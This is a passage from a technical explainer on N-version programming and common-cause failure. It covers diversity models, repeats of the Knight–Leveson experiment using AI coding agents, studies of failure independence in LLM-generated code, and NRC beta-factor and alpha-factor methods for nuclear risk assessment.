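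Even so, there is a good argument for mixing methods. Littlewood and Miller proved that if two A programs would have the same average joint pfd as two B programs, then one of each would have an average joint pfd no higher than that. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² ≥ 0 on every demand, θ_A θ_B is at most the average of θ_A² and θ_B², and averaging over demands gives the result. A manager with no reason to prefer either method for both channels should therefore use one method for each.

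Mixing methods can make joint failure more likely when one method is much worse than the other. Suppose method B has θ = 0.2 on A's hard demands and θ = 0.5 on another 1% of demands. Most of B's failures occur on demands that A's programs always handle correctly. But an A program and a B program fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is twice the probability for two A programs.

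Littlewood and Miller found no comparably simple rule for two-out-of-three voting. If each pair of methods shares some hard demands, two versions may often be wrong together and outvote the third. Three versions built by different methods can therefore do worse than three built by the same method.

### Averages and particular pairs

Both models describe averages over the programs that teams might have written, and an average is a poor guide to any one pair. An engineer has two actual programs, whose joint pfd can be anything from zero to the pfd of the better one. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, examined the 162 possible pairs that combine one Knight–Leveson program from each university. On average these pairs failed together about thirty times as often as independence predicts, but only 36 pairs had positively correlated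 failures. In 54 pairs both programs sometimes failed but never on the same case, and in the other 72 at least one program never failed.

The difficulty function θ(x) is rarely known, because estimating it for even one demand requires running many separately written programs on that demand, and a safety project usually has only two or three. AI-written code makes large samples easier to collect. For example, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) draws groups of three or five from a set of implementations and calculates the gain from voting as a fraction of the gain expected if failures were independent. This measures how much dependence reduces the benefit of voting for those programs, but it does not provide θ for a new project.

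An assessor can sometimes make a rougher estimate by dividing demands into classes and testing each class separately. Suppose two programs each have a pfd of 0.001, and all their failures occur during plant start-up, which accounts for 10% of demands. Each program's pfd during start-up is then 0.01. Even if the programs fail independently during start-up, they fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.01² = 10⁻⁵, ten times the product of their overall pfds. Difficulty probably varies within the class too, so Littlewood and colleagues treat this figure as a limit on the reliability that anyone should claim, not as an estimate of the true joint pfd.

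R. P. Hughes applied similar reasoning to hardware in 1987, replacing demands with operating conditions. Components may fail independently under any given level of stress, but high stress makes all of them more likely to fail, so their failures are correlated overall.

The averages also depend on how often each demand occurs, so they would not apply to an opponent who deliberately chose the hard ones.

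### Shared tests and contact between teams

Real teams are not completely isolated, since they often receive the same corrections to the specification and their programs often go through the same tests. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) extends the models to include testing, initially assuming that testers notice every failure and programmers repair every fault they find.

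Let ξ(x, t) be the probability that a randomly produced program still fails on x after debugging with test suite t, and let ζ(x) be the average of this over all the suites that testers might have used. If each program has its own randomly chosen suite, both still fail on x with probability ζ(x)². If they share one suite, the probability is

ζ(x)² + Var(ξ(x, T)),

where T is the randomly chosen suite and the variance is taken over possible suites. The extra term arises because a gap in a shared suite leaves the same weakness in both programs.

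Suppose, in the 1% example, that any given test suite has an even chance of exposing the faults behind a particular hard demand. Testing halves each program's average pfd to 0.0005, whether or not the programs share a suite. With separate suites, each program still fails on a hard demand with probability 0.05, so the joint pfd is 0.01 × 0.05² = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. With a shared suite, there is a 50% chance that neither program will fail on that demand after testing and a 50% chance that both still have a failure probability of 0.1. The joint pfd is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1² = 5 × 10⁻⁵, twice as high.

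Sharing a suite is still much better than not testing, which would leave the joint pfd at 10⁻⁴. If tests are expensive to write but cheap to run, Popov and Littlewood suggest running both suites on both programs, because removing more faults can matter more than keeping the programs different. If running the tests is the main expense, a separate suite for each program is better.

Some engineers instead run both programs on the same inputs and investigate whenever the outputs differ. This back-to-back testing doesn't require anyone to work out the right answers in advance, but it cannot detect a failure if both programs give the same wrong answer. If all coincident failures are of this kind, back-to-back testing makes each program more reliable without making the pair any safer. In the 1% example, it could eventually reduce each program's pfd from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, but the joint pfd would stay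 at 10⁻⁴, so whenever one program failed, the other would too.

Bishop (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs*, models faults instead of individual demands. In the model, programmers draw their faults from a common pool, and β is the proportion of one program's faults that the other also has. If testing removes faults from each program in a separate random order, β falls in proportion to the number of faults, so removing 90% of them reduces a β of 1% to 0.1%. If testing removes faults from both programs in the same order, β stays at about 1%, provided that common mistakes are as easy to find as rare ones. If testing removes the rare mistakes first, β rises. That last case would fit Knight and Leveson's suggestion that debugging leaves behind the misunderstandings that programmers share.

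Bishop's model also offers an explanation for why the benefit of a second program levelled off at about a hundredfold in van der Meulen's Online Judge data. If each program has pfd p, adding the second makes failure less likely by a factor of

1 / (β + (1 − β)² p).

With β = 0.01, the factor is about 9 when p is 0.1 and about 99 when p is 0.0001, and it cannot exceed 100. The formula assumes that shared and unshared faults cause failures equally often, and that faults found in only one program cause failures independently. The second assumption did not hold for the Knight–Leveson programs, so the match with the Online Judge data supports the model but does not confirm all of it.

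Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, distinguish between a shared background and a shared chance event. If all programmers learn from the same textbooks, the resulting blind spots are already part of θ, and the Eckhardt–Lee formula still holds. But if the client brings the deadline forward during the project, both teams have less time and both programs are likely to be worse than usual. This adds a further covariance, as a shared test suite does. A clarification sent to both teams has a similar effect, because it removes a likely mistake from both programs but may also give both teams the same view of the problem.

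Complete isolation is therefore not always best. Boeing rejected diverse software to avoid such isolation, but Salako and Strigini suggest that some communication between teams may improve each program by more than it increases their dependence. Coordination can even reduce dependence. Suppose two algorithms are suitable, each with θ = 0.2 on a separate 1% of demands and zero elsewhere, and each team picks one at random. Isolated teams pick the same algorithm half the time, so the average joint pfd is 2 × 10⁻⁴. If a manager requires the teams to pick different algorithms, the joint pfd is zero.

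The same mathematics applies to combining methods for finding faults. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues show in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that the benefit depends on how effective each technique is and how much the faults they miss overlap.

### Insurance against one bad version

Even a careful development process occasionally produces an unusually unreliable program. A second program protects against this, because a parallel pair's pfd can exceed a given limit only if both programs' pfds exceed it. If each project has a 10% chance of producing a program whose pfd exceeds the limit, and the two projects' results are independent, the pair's pfd has at most a 1% chance of exceeding it.

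This calculation multiplies probabilities, which assumes only that how well one project turns out does not affect how well the other does. Popov and colleagues consider this reasonable if the projects are carefully separated, at least for a given set of requirements. The calculation does not assume that the programs themselves fail independently, so the bound holds even if every failure of the better program coincides with a failure of the worse one.

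Suppose that 90% of programs have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴ and 10% have a pfd of 10⁻². Even in the worst case, pairing two programs reduces the average pfd just over fivefold, from about 0.0011 to 0.0002. The chance that the system has a pfd of 10⁻² falls tenfold, from 10% to 1%. An engineer who needs confidence in one particular system may care more about this tenfold reduction than about the lower average.

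The size of the benefit also depends on how long the system must work. In the Knight–Leveson data, pairing versions made a failure on a single demand about 64 times less likely, but it made the system only 3.5 times less likely ever to fail. Over a very long life, almost any fault that can cause a failure eventually will, so the relevant measure is the chance that the system never fails. For a parallel pair to have a 90% chance of never failing, each version needs only about a 68% chance of never failing. With two-out-of-three voting, each version needs about an 80% chance.

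Requiring different methods can also protect against having two unacceptable programs when nobody knows which method will work best. Suppose method A produces an unacceptable program 2% of the time and method B does so 20% of the time. If a manager requires one of each, both programs are unacceptable in 0.4% of projects. If developers choose freely and pick method A 70% of the time, each program has a 7.4% chance of being unacceptable, and both are unacceptable in about 0.55% of projects. Free choice makes two unacceptable programs less likely than requiring one of each only if developers pick method A more than about 76% of the time.

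If the manager knows that A is better, using it twice reduces the figure to 0.04%. But if A and B have different hard demands, a mixed pair might rarely fail even when both programs are poor, and using A twice gives up that advantage. Popov and colleagues have no theory that predicts how large the advantage would be in a particular project.

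## The experiment repeated with AI coding agents

N-version programming used to be expensive because each version needed its own team of programmers. AI coding agents, which are language models with tools to write, run and correct code, have removed most of that cost. In June 2026 Javier Ron, Benoit Baudry and Martin Monperrus used agents to repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original specification. Derek Jones, who studies software engineering data, compares the two experiments in *reliability via n version programming*.

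Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had earlier worked together on *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024), a tool that uses a language model to rewrite an existing program in several ways and keeps the variants that a checking tool can prove equivalent to it. These variants protect against compiler bugs but repeat any mistake in the original program. In the 2026 experiment, the agents started from the written specification, as the students had.

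### From 69 configurations to 48 programs

The researchers combined five agent systems (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini, Cursor and OpenCode) with various models and three languages (Pascal, Python and Rust). Each of the 69 resulting configurations produced one program. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random acceptance cases, and 48 did. Of the other 21, twelve never delivered what the task required, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong answer. All six Cursor programs passed, but only 10 of OpenCode's 18 did.

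The researchers then ran the 48 programs on the same million random cases and compared their outputs with a reference program's. Twenty-seven never failed, and the worst failed on 10,469 cases, or about 1%. On average, the programs failed 387 times, compared with about 700 for the students' programs. As Jones points out, this doesn't show that agents write more reliable code than people, because later experiments with human programmers also had much lower failure rates than the 1986 one.

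Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would be about 115, which is 29.2 standard deviations lower. The researchers also tested each language separately.

| Programs | Number | Coincident failures predicted | Coincident failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 115 | 429 |
| Python | 18 | 24 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 4.9 | 419 |
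| Pascal | 13 | 2.7 | 419 |

The overall excess is 3.7-fold, compared with tenfold in 1986, but one program lowers it considerably. The worst program fails so often that it would fail together with many of the others by chance, and the published failure counts imply that it accounts for about 85 of the 115 coincident failures predicted under independence. Without it, the prediction drops to about 31, while the observed number would hardly change because many other programs fail on the same cases. The excess would then be about fourteenfold.

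### The wrong circle

Most of the faulty programs went wrong on two of the fifteen conditions, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same unless the triangle they form has an angle above 90°, in which case the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter and the circumcircle is bigger.

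For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) all fit in a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the specification allows a radius of 6, a program that uses the circumcircle will wrongly report that they don't fit.

The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of these pairs they failed on exactly the same cases. Changing the agent made only a modest difference. Among pairs where both programs failed at least once, the failures were identical in 65% of pairs from the same agent and 55% of pairs from different agents. Codex was the only agent whose programs never failed in the published results.

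Jones obtained a somewhat different version of the data, in which Codex programs fail too. In Shape of Code's *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (2026), he took a Rust program from Claude Code and a Pascal program from Codex that had each failed 421 times, and ran both on five new sets of a million cases. Their failure totals usually differed, but never by more than two. On one set, for example, they were 374 and 372. The programs were therefore probably not quite equivalent, but they were so similar that pairing them would achieve almost nothing.

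The acceptance test was unlikely to catch the shared fault, because a program that fails on 419 cases in a million has about a 92% chance of passing it.

Some other disagreements with the reference program may not have been mistakes. The specification asks whether an angle differs from 180° by more than a given amount, and several Gemini programs measured the angle from the other side. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the required comparison function treats nearly equal numbers as equal, so the methods can give different answers close to the threshold. The researchers attributed these disagreements to an ambiguity in the specification.

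When many programs disagree with a reference on the same cases, the reference may be wrong. *CO · FAILURE* (2026) originally reported 17 mathematics questions, out of 330, that all 67 language models got wrong. A later audit traced 16 of them to grading errors and the other to a truncated answer, so no such questions remained. In the repeat of the Knight–Leveson experiment, the researchers read the faulty code and found the mistaken circumcircle calculation in it, which confirmed that the programs were wrong.

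### What voting removed

The researchers formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs, 17,296 in all, and calculated how often a majority vote would fail. The average fell from 387 failures for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 11,844 trios never failed. They called this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Their published counts are enough for some further calculations that they did not publish, and these give a less favourable picture.

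Any trio with at least two programs that never fail will never fail either. With 27 such programs among the 48, the number of these trios is

(27 × 26 / 2) × 21 + (27 × 26 × 25 / 6) = 7,371 + 2,925 = 10,296.

So 87% of the trios that never failed were certain not to fail, because two of their programs made no errors and the third could not outvote them. The other 1,548 trios each had at least two imperfect programs, but these never outvoted the correct answer.

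A simple assumption accounts for the 5,452 trios that did fail. Suppose that 18 programs all fail on the same 419 cases, and that two others share a separate set of 10. A trio fails on the 419 cases if it contains at least two of the 18, and the number of such trios is

(18 × 17 / 2) × 30 + (18 × 17 × 16 / 6) = 4,590 + 816 = 5,406.

Another 46 trios contain both of the programs that share the 10 cases. Added to the 5,406 trios that fail on the 419 cases, they make 5,452, exactly the number that failed. The assumption also gives the right number of coincident failures (419 + 10 = 429) and the right average for a trio, since (5,406 × 419 + 46 × 10) / 17,296 = 130.99. The published correlations also fit, and suggest that 16 of the 18 programs fail only on the 419 cases, while the other two, including the worst program, also fail on other cases.

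It is then possible to work out which failures voting removed.

| Source of failures | Average per program | Average per trio |
|---|---|---|
| The 419 cases shared by 18 programs | 157 | 131 |
| The 10 cases shared by two programs | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Cases on which only one program fails | 230 | 0 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting eliminated every failure unique to one program but only a sixth of those from the shared fault, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. On the 419 cases, the difficulty function θ is about 18/48, or 0.375. That is only a little below 0.5, so a majority is wrong nearly as often as a single program. Groups of five would still fail on these cases about 27% of the time.

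Most of the failures that occurred in only one program came from the worst program. Without it, single programs would average about 173 failures and trios about 123, so voting would reduce failures by a factor of 1.4 instead of 3. Voting among the students' programs had reduced failures by a factor of 19.

Voting protected against the one bad program. The worst trio failed on 419 cases, compared with 10,469 for the worst program. But the chance of getting a system with any failures fell only from 44% to 32%.

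These results come from one specification and depend largely on one shared mistake. Each configuration produced only one program, so the experiment cannot show how much an agent's programs vary from one attempt to the next. If the agents wrote 48 new programs, the share with the wrong circle might be well above or below 18 in 48, and the benefit of voting depends heavily on that share. If more than half the programs had the fault, voting would make failures on those 419 cases more common.

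### Twelve models on 224 problems

A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, addresses both limits. Nogueira and colleagues asked twelve language models to solve 224 problems like those in programming contests, each in five languages. They used three prompts: a plain request, a request to reason step by step and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt. Three basic tests eliminated 41% of the programs. The rest went through ten ordinary tests per problem and about twenty more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

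If two programs fail independently, and they fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, they should share F₁F₂/T failures on average. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than this on the ordinary tests, and 72% did on the edge cases, as one would expect if unusual inputs are hard for every model.

Nogueira and colleagues calculate in four steps what fraction of the gain expected under independence voting achieves:

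1. Find the average reliability of the members, where a program scores 1 if it passes every test for the problem and 0 otherwise.
2. Calculate the probability that a majority vote would pass every test if each program kept its own failure rate but failed independently. Subtracting the average from step 1 gives the available gain.
3. Check whether the vote really does pass every test, score it 1 or 0, and subtract the same average. This is the actual gain.
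4. Add up the actual gains over all groups and divide by the sum of the available gains.

Suppose that program A passes all 30 tests, while B and C each fail three. The average reliability is 1/3. If B and C failed independently, they would both fail a given test with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the vote would pass all 30 tests with probability 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. The available gain is 0.74 − 0.33 = 0.41. Now suppose there are many groups like this one, and B and C share a failed test in half of them. Voting succeeds in the other half, so the average actual gain is 0.5 − 0.33 = 0.17. The ratio is 0.17/0.41, which is also about 0.41.

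The study's results were close to this example, except when all the programs in a group came from the same model.

| Programs in the group | Ratio for groups of three | Ratio for groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
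| Different prompts | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most. Using different prompts made almost no difference, so asking a model for an unconventional solution is a poor way to force diversity.

Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The study defines reliability as the chance of passing every test, but only about 68% of the programs that survived the filter did so. That is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.88, so these figures should be treated with some caution.

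No combination of models did better than the best model alone. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. One pair of weak models got worse as the number of versions rose to five. These results are a reason to measure the strongest model alone before combining models.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs from fifteen problems. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall quantities, such as the dimensions of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it. Nogueira and colleagues call this an illusion of diversity. The term fits the programs' reasoning, but a vote depends on which inputs cause failures. If programs with the same fault fail on different inputs, as some of the students' programs did, a vote can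 still correct their errors. However, they might fail together on a different set of inputs.

Nogueira and colleagues consider contest problems a best case for independence because they have clear specifications and one correct answer. But they removed problems that nearly all programs solved or nearly all failed, leaving 224 of 1,651, so the results describe problems on which programs fail fairly often. In the Online Judge data, programs fell further short of independence as they became more reliable, and this study cannot show whether AI-written programs do the same.

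### Pairing AI programs with human ones

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) returned to the Online Judge in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, comparing its human programs with AI-written ones for three of the same problems. They used 14 models, four languages and, where the model allowed it, five settings for output randomness. After removing programs that failed every test, they had 19,070 human programs and about 40,500 AI-written ones. João Campos worked on both this study and the one with 224 problems, and he presents them as two parts of one research effort in *Revisiting Software Diversity with LLMs* (2026).

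Almeida and colleagues trimmed the pools as van der Meulen had and calculated how much less likely a parallel pair was to fail than a single program. The table gives this factor for two of the problems, 3n+1 and Factovisors. Factovisors asks whether one number divides the factorial of another.

| Pair | 3n+1, average pfd 10⁻⁴ | Factovisors, average pfd 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Two human programs | 168 | 212 |
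| Two AI programs | 3,345 | 119 |
| One of each | 6,342 | 407 |
| Value under independence | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Mixed pairs did best on both problems, and in some parts of the 3n+1 data they failed together less often than independence predicts. This illustrates Littlewood and Miller's argument for mixing methods, because human and model programs tended to fail on different inputs. On 3,725 of the 5,000 test cases for 3n+1, about 43% of the human programs failed, but only 2.5% of those from commercial models did. The tested range contains exactly 3,725 possible inputs where the first number is larger than the second, so these failures almost certainly come from the oversight that van der Meulen found in thousands of programs. Programmers have discussed the problem online for years, and the commercial models may have learned about this trap. Programs from smaller models that anyone can download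 failed on the same cases about as often as human programs did.

The largest factors in the study are less informative. For a third problem, Factors and Factorials, Almeida and colleagues report that among the most reliable programs, human pairs did better than AI pairs, with a factor of 2,093 against 1,206. These factors probably reflect the sizes of the two pools, since 2,091 human programs and 1,205 AI programs had passed every test. If a pool of n programs contains only one imperfect program, with pfd p, the average pfd is p/n. A random pair fails only if the draw picks that program twice, so the average for pairs is p/n² and the factor is n. The comparison therefore seems to contain almost no information about diversity. The figures in the table do not match the pool sizes in this way, but they also depend on a small number of imperfect programs. With 5,000 test cases, a program that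 fails even once has a pfd of at least 0.0002, so in a pool with an average pfd of 10⁻⁵, at least 95% of the programs must have passed every test.

Newer models outperform many of those tested in each of the three studies, and better models may make fewer of these mistakes. Whether the remaining mistakes will overlap less depends partly on what causes them.

### Shared training data

Language models learn to program from existing code, much of it the same public code. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Tockey (2026) argues that this alone should make their failures overlap. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson had found that human programmers tend to make the same mistakes. If programmers still do, existing code is full of those mistakes, and models trained on it should repeat them. Jones (2026) replied that developers can reduce the overlap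 by using several models and languages. He suggested combining Chinese and American models, since companies in the two countries may train on text from different cultures.

There is some evidence that models pick up common mistakes. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) tested models on code that exists in both a buggy and a corrected form. The models produced the buggy form more often, even though their training data contained more corrections than bugs overall. This tendency was strongest where they had seen only the bug. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that bugs in AI-written code often resemble common human errors, although different models tend to produce different types of bug on the same task. Almeida and colleagues think overlapping training data is the likely reason AI-written programs fail together.

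None of this traces a specific coincident failure to specific training data. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, 2026) reviews 114 papers on how flaws in training data lead to flaws in generated code, and lists controlled attribution as an open research need. The wrong circle might come from code that many models learned from. It might also be an easy mistake for anyone to make, since the circumcircle has a well-known formula and gives the right answer for many triangles. Eckhardt and Lee's model covers both possibilities, but the remedies differ. Training models on different data would help with inherited mistakes, while a clearer specification or better tests would help with a condition that is hard for everyone.

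The 224-problem study allows a rough check of Jones's suggestion. For each pair of models, Nogueira and colleagues calculated how many standard deviations the number of shared failures was above the number expected if the models failed independently. The least correlated pair, at 0.80, was GPT-OSS and Gemini-2.0-flash, both American. Claude-3.0-Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2, one American and one Chinese, were among the most correlated, at 2.40. But both are weak models, and weak models tended to make the same simple errors wherever they came from. A fair test would compare models of similar ability trained on different data.

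## How nuclear risk assessment puts numbers on common-cause failure

Software researchers can run dozens of programs on a million inputs and count how often they fail together. A nuclear plant has only a few emergency generators, and they rarely fail, so risk analysts use failure records from many plants to estimate how likely the generators are to fail together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has published guidance on how to do this since the 1980s. Its methods give usable numbers for duplicate equipment of similar design, but hardly any for safeguards of different designs.

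A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome, such as the loss of all emergency power, and works back to the combinations of component failures that would cause it. Analysts estimate the probability of each component failure and combine them to get the probability of the outcome. Suppose a plant loses emergency power only if generators A and B both fail. If the tree includes only those two failures, analysts multiply their probabilities, which assumes the failures are independent. They therefore add a third event, the failure of both generators from a shared cause, which would cause the outcome by itself.

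### What counts as a common-cause failure

*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the traditional definition of a common-cause failure as "the simultaneous failure of redundant components due to a shared cause". The paper is by staff of the NRC and of Idaho National Laboratory (INL), which maintains the NRC's failure database.

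Failures can count as simultaneous even if they happen hours apart. If one generator fails in the morning and the other in the afternoon, the plant has no emergency power unless someone has repaired the first. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the regulator's own staff, has analysts look at failures within the same 24 hours when they model the loss of a support system such as cooling water.

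Common-cause probabilities are meant to cover the shared causes that remain after analysts have modelled the connections they know about, such as a maintenance mistake that someone repeats on every relief valve. A power supply shared by several valves is a connection that analysts can model. If it fails, none of the valves will open, although nothing is wrong with the valves themselves. Analysts can put the supply in the fault tree as a separate event with its own probability. Some of the NRC's models leave it out, so the common-cause probability for the valves has to cover it. The handbook tells analysts to add the supply to the tree if they are assessing a fault in it.

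Digital control systems can have both kinds of dependence. If two redundant channels run the same faulty software, they can have a common-cause failure in the traditional sense. If one controller operates many pumps and valves, its failure disables them all, and people often call this a common-cause failure too. Ma and colleagues recommend modelling the controller's failure explicitly, like that of the power supply.

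### The beta factor

The simplest model has one parameter, the beta factor (β). If Q is the probability that a component fails on demand from any cause, β is the fraction of Q that comes from causes shared with the other components in its group. The rest, (1 − β)Q, comes from causes that affect only that component. The model assumes that a shared cause always disables the whole group.

Consider a system with two trains, where a train is a complete set of equipment that can do the job alone. Both trains fail if each has a separate failure or if a shared cause disables them together, so

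P(both fail) ≈ [(1 − β)Q]² + βQ.

With the illustrative values Q = 10⁻³ and β = 0.1, separate failures contribute 0.0000008 to the probability that both trains fail, and the shared cause contributes 0.0001. The shared cause therefore accounts for almost all of that probability, and its contribution nearly equals the covariance between the two trains' failures.

| Trains | Probability that all fail if independent | Probability that all fail with β = 0.1 |
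|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.008 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 1.000 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 10⁻¹² | 1.000 × 10⁻⁴ |

The second train makes failure about ten times less likely, but the third reduces the remaining probability by less than 1%. No number of extra trains can bring the probability below βQ. To go lower, an engineer has to make the components more reliable, reduce the share of failures that come from shared causes, or add something that the same causes don't affect. Bishop's model of software faults has the same kind of limit.

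US plant operators have mostly replaced the beta factor with more detailed models, but the NRC still considers it useful where data are scarce. The beta factor assumes that every shared cause disables every component, though many do not.

### Shared causes that disable only part of a group

The multiple Greek letter model keeps β and adds a parameter for each component beyond the second. In a group of three, β is the probability that a component's failure has a cause that also disables at least one of the other two, and γ is the probability that such a cause disables both of them.

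Let Q₁ be the probability that a cause disables one particular component and no others. Q₂ is the same for one particular pair, and Q₃ for all three. Then

Q₁ = (1 − β)Q,
Q₂ = ½β(1 − γ)Q,
Q₃ = βγQ.

The ½ is there because a component that fails with just one other could fail with either of the remaining two. If γ = 0.4 in the earlier example, Q₁ = 9 × 10⁻⁴, Q₂ = 3 × 10⁻⁵ and Q₃ = 4 × 10⁻⁵.

All three components can fail from one cause, from a cause that disables a pair plus a separate failure of the third, or from three separate failures. The total is

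Q₃ + 3Q₁Q₂ + Q₁³ ≈ 4.0 × 10⁻⁵.

The beta factor model gave 10⁻⁴, two and a half times as much. The third train also helps more than it does in that model. Any two of these trains fail together with a probability of about 7.1 × 10⁻⁵, so adding the third cuts the probability of failure by a factor of 1.8, compared with a factor of a thousand if the trains failed independently.

The beta factor model can underestimate the probability of failure. If the plant needs two of its three trains, the system fails when any two trains fail. The probability of this is about 3Q₂ + Q₃ + 3Q₁² = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, but the beta factor model gives only 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ because it leaves out shared causes that disable exactly two trains.

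The Greek letters are hard to estimate directly from failure records. The NRC uses alpha factors instead, which are simple proportions of events. If nₖ is the number of failure events in which exactly k components of a group failed, then

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ),

where m is the size of the group. If analysts have records of 100 failure events in groups of three, and 90 involve one component, six involve two and four involve all three, then α₁ = 0.90, α₂ = 0.06 and α₃ = 0.04.

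### Why the testing schedule matters

To turn these proportions into probabilities, an analyst needs to know how the plants tested their equipment. Under staggered testing, operators test one component at a time, usually so that the others stay available. If it fails, they may then test its partners too. The probability that a cause disables one specific set of k components is then

Qₖ = αₖQ / C(m − 1, k − 1),

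where C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose a component's k − 1 partners from the m − 1 others. With the 100 events above and Q = 10⁻³, this gives the same three values as the Greek letter example.

Under non-staggered testing, operators test the whole group together, and the formula becomes

Qₖ = [k / C(m − 1, k − 1)] × (αₖ / αₜ) × Q,

where αₜ = α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ is the average number of components that fail in an event.

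| | Components tested one at a time | Components tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Q₁ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Q₂ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Q₃ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ |

The same records therefore give a probability of triple failure that is 2.6 times higher if the plants tested all their components together. When every test covers the whole group, the relevant share is the fraction of failed components that failed as part of a triple. In the 100 events, 90 + 12 + 12 = 114 components failed, and 12 of them, or 10.5%, were part of a triple. With staggered testing, each event comes to light when one component fails its own test. The operators then find that both partners have failed too in four of the 100 events, so the relevant share is 4%.

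Failure reports often don't record the testing schedule. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, examines emergency diesel generators, where the schedule is easier to infer. If one generator is out of service, US operating rules require checks on the remaining generator within 24 hours, so Degonish treats the records as coming from staggered tests. On that assumption, the probability that a shared cause stops both generators in a pair from starting is 1.9 × 10⁻⁵.

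If the records had come from tests of both generators together, the non-staggered formula would give 3.8 × 10⁻⁵. Degonish's table lists 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ in this case too, apparently because the calculation omits the factor k, which is 2 for a pair. With the correct figures, the assumption about testing changes the result by a factor of two, which supports the paper's argument better than the printed figures do.

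Software can introduce the same error. Rowlands and El-Shanawany (2014), in *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models*, found that a widely known risk program, RiskSpectrum, used the formula for non-staggered tests, although the NRC's published alpha factors assume staggered ones. They suggest dividing each αₖ by k before entering it in the program, which brought the results within about 1.5% of the correct values in their example. Without this step, the estimated probability is nearly double the correct value for two components failing together, and nearly triple for three.

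### From failure reports to alpha factors

Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021), in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, describe how US estimates of common-cause failure have developed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its first set from the current database in 1998, using reports from 1980 to 1995. Analysts at Idaho National Laboratory (INL) search later reports for failures with a shared cause, and two of them review each event. A risk analyst then checks the results, and experts from outside INL do a final review. Analysts can still interpret the same report differently.

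Many events are partial or doubtful cases of common-cause failure. One pump may have failed while another showed only signs of the same damage, or two may have failed weeks apart from causes that only look alike. Analysts describe each event with an impact vector, a list of weights for the possibilities that no component failed, exactly one failed, exactly two failed, and so on. They set the weights by judging how badly each component was degraded, how close together in time the failures were, and how likely they were to share a cause.

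For example, Degonish lists a 2008 event in which poor maintenance affected a group of five diesel generators. One failed while running, and the other four were slightly degraded. Analysts gave the failed generator a failure probability of 1 and the others 0.1 each. To use this event for a plant with only two generators, they imagine that those two are a random pair from the five. The pair includes the failed generator with probability 0.4, and its partner then fails with probability 0.1. Otherwise both are among the degraded ones, and they both fail with probability 0.01. The event therefore counts as

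0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.046

of a double failure. It also counts as 0.468 of a single failure, and the remaining weight goes to the possibility that neither generator fails.

Applying failure data from a small group of components to a larger group is harder, because the analyst has to guess whether the cause would also have disabled the extra components. INL's method uses a parameter for the chance that each extra component would have failed. The parameter's recommended maximum was 0.85 until 2003, when analysts judged that value very conservative and lowered it to 0.50.

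Even after decades of operation, most types of component have had very few common-cause failures. Analysts therefore start from a prior distribution, which expresses what they would expect before looking at the records for that type. The generic prior for a pair combines events from every kind of component between 1997 and 2015. It has two parameters, a = 0.469 and b = 22.4, and implies that about 2% of failure events involve both components. Bayes' theorem combines it with the new records in a simple way:

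α₂ = (a + n₂) / (a + b + n₁ + n₂).

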